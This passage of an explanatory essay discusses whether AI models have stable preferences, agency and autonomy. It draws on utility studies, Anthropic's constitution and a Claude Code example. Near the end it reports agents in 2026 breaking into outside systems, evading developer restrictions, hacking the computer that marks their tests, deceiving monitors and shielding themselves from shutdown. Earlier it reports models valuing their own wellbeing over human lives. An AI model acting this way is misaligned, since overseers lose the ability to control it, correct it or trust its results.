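Since nobody wrote these criteria down, researchers have to infer them from what models do. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

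They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in utility between two outcomes into a probability. If the average utility of *x* is one unit higher than that of *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If a model chose at random, no utility function would predict its answers.

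The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

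Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted this exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If they are right, training can produce a fairly orderly set of criteria that nobody intended. But most of their evidence consists of preferences the models stated in hypothetical choices, where the answers had no real consequences.

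Other researchers doubted that such results describe a model in general. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, criticised survey-style tests of models' cultural values for assuming, often without checking, that the answers are stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested Mazeika's method by having five models choose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task.

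The broad order of the 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the details varied. On average, 60.8 per cent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

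This instability may have arisen because the models were working out what an essay of that kind would contain, much as somebody can write a debating speech without believing it. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. Either way, the manager should test the agent on loading schedules, not on essays. The question matters more for autonomy, because Bratman's self-governing agent has a standpoint that is coherent enough to show where she stands, and a model whose values really changed with the type of document would have several standpoints.

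A model can also be coherent without being stable within a single task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's coherence about the economic content of its options from its indifference to economically irrelevant features. For example, a model could rank gambles sensibly and still lean towards whichever option was labelled "A".

### Preferences that don't motivate

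The worker's concern for her colleagues shows in her work as well as in her answers to questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of models. They first measured seven models' preferences about policies and about saving people or animals of various kinds. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

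| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version | Model-and-task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to make an effort against not doing so | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models did not write better when the outcome at stake was one they had ranked highly. They had room to improve, because they wrote better when told to. The sponsor also affected their work, which got worse when winning would fund something harmful (judges preferred it only 40.5 per cent of the time).

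This is strong evidence against treating the rankings as motives in general. But a good translator who prefers cats to dogs may also take equal care whichever animals the profits go to, and her preference could still affect which charity she recommends. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern in models: preferences predicted advice about donations and some refusals, but had mixed or no effects on performance.

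*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found another gap between models' answers and their behavior. It used models' expressed preferences to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

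In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. Twenty models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For output of the same length, models generally chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

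The models also chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred questions that the researchers had based on what models write when they are free to write anything, mostly contemplative prose about subjects like memory and attention. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because developers have no obvious reason to train them into a model. For example, models avoid alphabetical lists, though customers will pay for them.

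That is plausible but unproven. The researchers couldn't compare the finished models with versions that had only learned to predict text, so they don't know which stage of training produced which preference. The preference for contemplative questions may also mean only that models tend to choose prompts that lead to text they would probably have written anyway. But we often identify a person's hobbies in much the same way, by what she does on a free afternoon. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and by that definition these models have preferences. But none of these experiments tested whether a model endorses its preferences.

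### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Even perfectly stable preferences would come from training, so we would need to know whether they could be a model's own. Anthropic takes a position on this in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It is a long description of the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and is used in training. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, because it wants Claude to use judgement in cases that rules would get wrong.

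Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to hold these values as its own. It writes that "everyone's character comes from somewhere" and points out that genes, culture and upbringing shape human preferences too. It hopes Claude can at least have the freedom of acting in ways that are coherent and rational and that it endorses as an expression of who it is. This is close to a structural account of autonomy, and Frankfurt would probably agree that the source of the values doesn't matter if the endorsement is real.

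But the same training produced both the values and the endorsement of them. Anthropic admits this, and says it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. The recruit's agreement with her manager also had causes, but he gave her a reason and left her to think about it, rather than adjusting her brain until she agreed. If the same training could have made a model endorse almost any document, including one that recommended loading leaking crates, its endorsement would tell us little about whether it had weighed the reasons.

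Anthropic could reply that Claude has also learned from an enormous number of texts that Anthropic didn't write, including good arguments against Anthropic's views. Claude therefore has material for criticising the constitution, much as the mercenary could use things he had learned elsewhere to turn against his father's values. Researchers could investigate whether Claude uses that material. A model that found a real fault in the constitution, and kept objecting when agreement would have earned a better score, would give better evidence of endorsement than one that always agreed.

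The comparison with upbringing also works better for the character a model is first trained to have than for later changes. A network that can imitate both a safety manual and a reckless foreman doesn't yet have settled values for training to override, so on Mele's distinction its developers are closer to designers than to manipulators. If they later retrain a model that does have settled values, they are more like the dean in Mele's example who has Beth brainwashed, unless they can change the model's values by giving it reasons.

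A further objection is that Anthropic doesn't leave everything to Claude's judgement. The constitution sets a few limits that Claude must never cross, however good the argument for crossing them seems. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Claude may object and refuse to help, but may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Someone who must keep a criterion even when she thinks the reasons are against it doesn't seem to govern herself in that respect.

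Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values are good. An agent could accept that reason, just as someone who may have drunk too much can sensibly let a friend decide whether she is fit to drive, because her own judgement is in doubt. It would be different if the friend decided without her consent, and developers don't ask a model's permission before training it.

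Chai and Railton are less comfortable with control. They think aligning machines with the wishes of whoever runs them sounds authoritarian if AI agents are to live among us, and dangerous if the people in charge are malicious. Children become safe to leave alone by learning to judge situations for themselves, and from the age of three or four they resist requests that seem harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton want AI agents to learn a similar self-control based on widely shared ethical principles. But they warn that independent judgement is riskier in an AI, because people inherit social instincts from a long evolutionary history and AI agents don't.

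### Testing a coding agent

It may be easier to tell whether a model is an agent at all than whether its values are its own, which is a question about autonomy. Suppose the manager asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, why the warehouse's program keeps skipping crates that are a day overdue. Claude Code reads the files, finds a faulty date comparison, corrects it and runs the program again to check.

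Chai and Railton think of agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Capacity | Claude Code in this case |
|---|---|
| Representation | It keeps track of the files and of what it has tried |
| Goal-directedness | It works towards a schedule that includes overdue crates |
| Expectation | It can predict what a change will do, though it may not assign each option a value |
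| Decision-making | It selects a change and makes it |
| Planning and self-monitoring | It breaks the job into steps and checks its progress |
| Learning | It revises its diagnosis if a test fails, although its parameters don't change |
| Autonomy | It can do all this without help until it finishes or needs permission |

This is a much richer profile than that of a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny even the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) also describes agency as a profile, with dimensions of goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Claude Code would score well for goal-directedness. Its direct impact is limited, since it can change the schedule but not lift a crate. It can also give the faulty comparison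 as its reason for the correction, but we would need to know that this reason led to the change and wasn't an explanation it produced afterwards.

Profiles like these describe what a system can do but don't identify which part of a larger process is the agent. To address this, *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper represents a situation as a causal graph, with a variable for each thing that can happen and another for the mechanism behind it. In an agent, changing the mechanism by which actions lead to outcomes also changes the mechanism that selects the actions.

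Suppose somebody rewires the crate robot so that its "load" command throws the crate on the floor. The robot will keep giving the command until its programmer notices and rewrites the code, so the adaptation comes from the programmer. If a command that usually tests the scheduling program started deleting files instead, Claude Code would probably stop using it once it saw what had happened, so it passes the test in a way that the crate robot doesn't. Some of Claude Code's other habits might change only if its developers trained it again, and for those habits the adaptation comes from the training process.

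In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A network that had only learned to predict existing text would not qualify on these grounds, because it would never have learned from the effects of its own actions. Developers do train coding agents by reinforcement. The learning is over by the time the manager makes her request, but that needn't matter, since a chess player who has stopped improving still plays to win. It is less clear whether Claude Code acts for reasons in Butlin's sense. It can write out a plan and compare alternatives, but researchers would have to show that this works as a search through possible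 futures and doesn't just read like one.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil instead set a threshold for agency. On their view, three things constantly influence what an agent does: its accessible history, its environment and an adaptive repertoire of ways to act. The agent's actions change all three, and it forms new goals while pursuing its original ones. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents. Coscientist, a system that planned and carried out chemical experiments, had a fixed set of four tools and lost its memory of each experiment when it moved on to the next. Some simulated characters that remembered their experiences and made plans met the conditions, but only inside their simulated town.

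That verdict is now out of date for at least some systems. Chai and Railton observe that most modern AI agents have memory, planning, tools and some ability to adapt. Claude Code can write a new tool when it needs one and save notes for later sessions. If it noted that this warehouse often mixes up dates, and decided to check the dates first on its next job, it would come close to the threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil might still object that people prescribe what such a system should learn, but they don't require an agent to have written its first goals. They think a designer or, metaphorically, nature supplies those for every autonomous system.

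### Who sets the goals

Claude Code chose to look at the dates while doing a job the manager had chosen. Chai and Railton write that people still mostly specify the end goals of current AI agents, and that the agents are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. They don't consider this limit inherent to agency, since animals and people change their end goals as well as their means.

Developers' own accounts from September 2026 fit this description. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported that month that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Both companies were measuring their own products, and even if their reports are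 accurate, an AI system can lead a project that somebody else decided was worth doing.

Wang and colleagues also tested what their twenty models did without an assigned task, giving them free time, a web browser and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. More capable models did more. Each session lasted at most ten turns and began with a researcher telling the model to do whatever it wanted. The models did choose what to pursue, but choosing an activity for one short session is far from keeping an end goal for years and giving up other things for it.

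Several AI agents also broke into outside computer systems or evaded their developers' restrictions in 2026, but an agent can depart from an instruction without choosing its own criterion. An agent that has to pass a test might break into the computer that marks the test because it is still pursuing the goal it was given. Chai and Railton mention similar risks, such as agents that deceive their monitors or protect themselves from being switched off in order to finish a task. The worker who leaves a leaking crate also departs from her employer's general rule, but she does so because she cares about something the rule left out. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

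### Agency, autonomy and responsibility

Claude Code has a good claim to minimal agency. It passes Chai and Railton's test comfortably and Kenton's at least within a session. Anyone who denies it agency needs a condition that these tests leave out, such as Jaeger's requirement that an agent make its own physical parts. The fact that people supplied its goals doesn't rule out agency, since a new employee gets almost all her goals at work from her manager and is still an agent.

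Autonomous agency is much more doubtful. Claude Code can deal with cases that nobody foresaw and can give reasons for what it does, which the crate robot could not. On a structural account, its autonomy would also depend on whether its values fit together and whether it endorses them on reflection. The evidence on coherence is mixed, because models' broad rankings are stable but the details change with the task. Nobody has a good way to tell a model's endorsement from a trained habit of agreeing. On a history-sensitive account, its autonomy would depend on whether its training overrode earlier values and left it able to revise the ones it has now. The fact that no programmer wrote down its criteria would not settle the question on either account.

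Responsibility requires something else. Chai and Railton suggest treating AI agents somewhat like companies, which can follow or break rules. The law holds a company to account as a unit, although it has no unified mind or moral emotions. Courts can fine a company, take away its licence or break it up. This works largely because a company has money to lose and managers who want to avoid losing it. If Claude Code had deleted the warehouse's schedule, Anthropic, the warehouse or whoever gave the agent access to the files would have to pay any fine. They could retrain the agent or stop using it, but that would be a precaution against another accident, like scrapping Ted's robot after it shot the postman.
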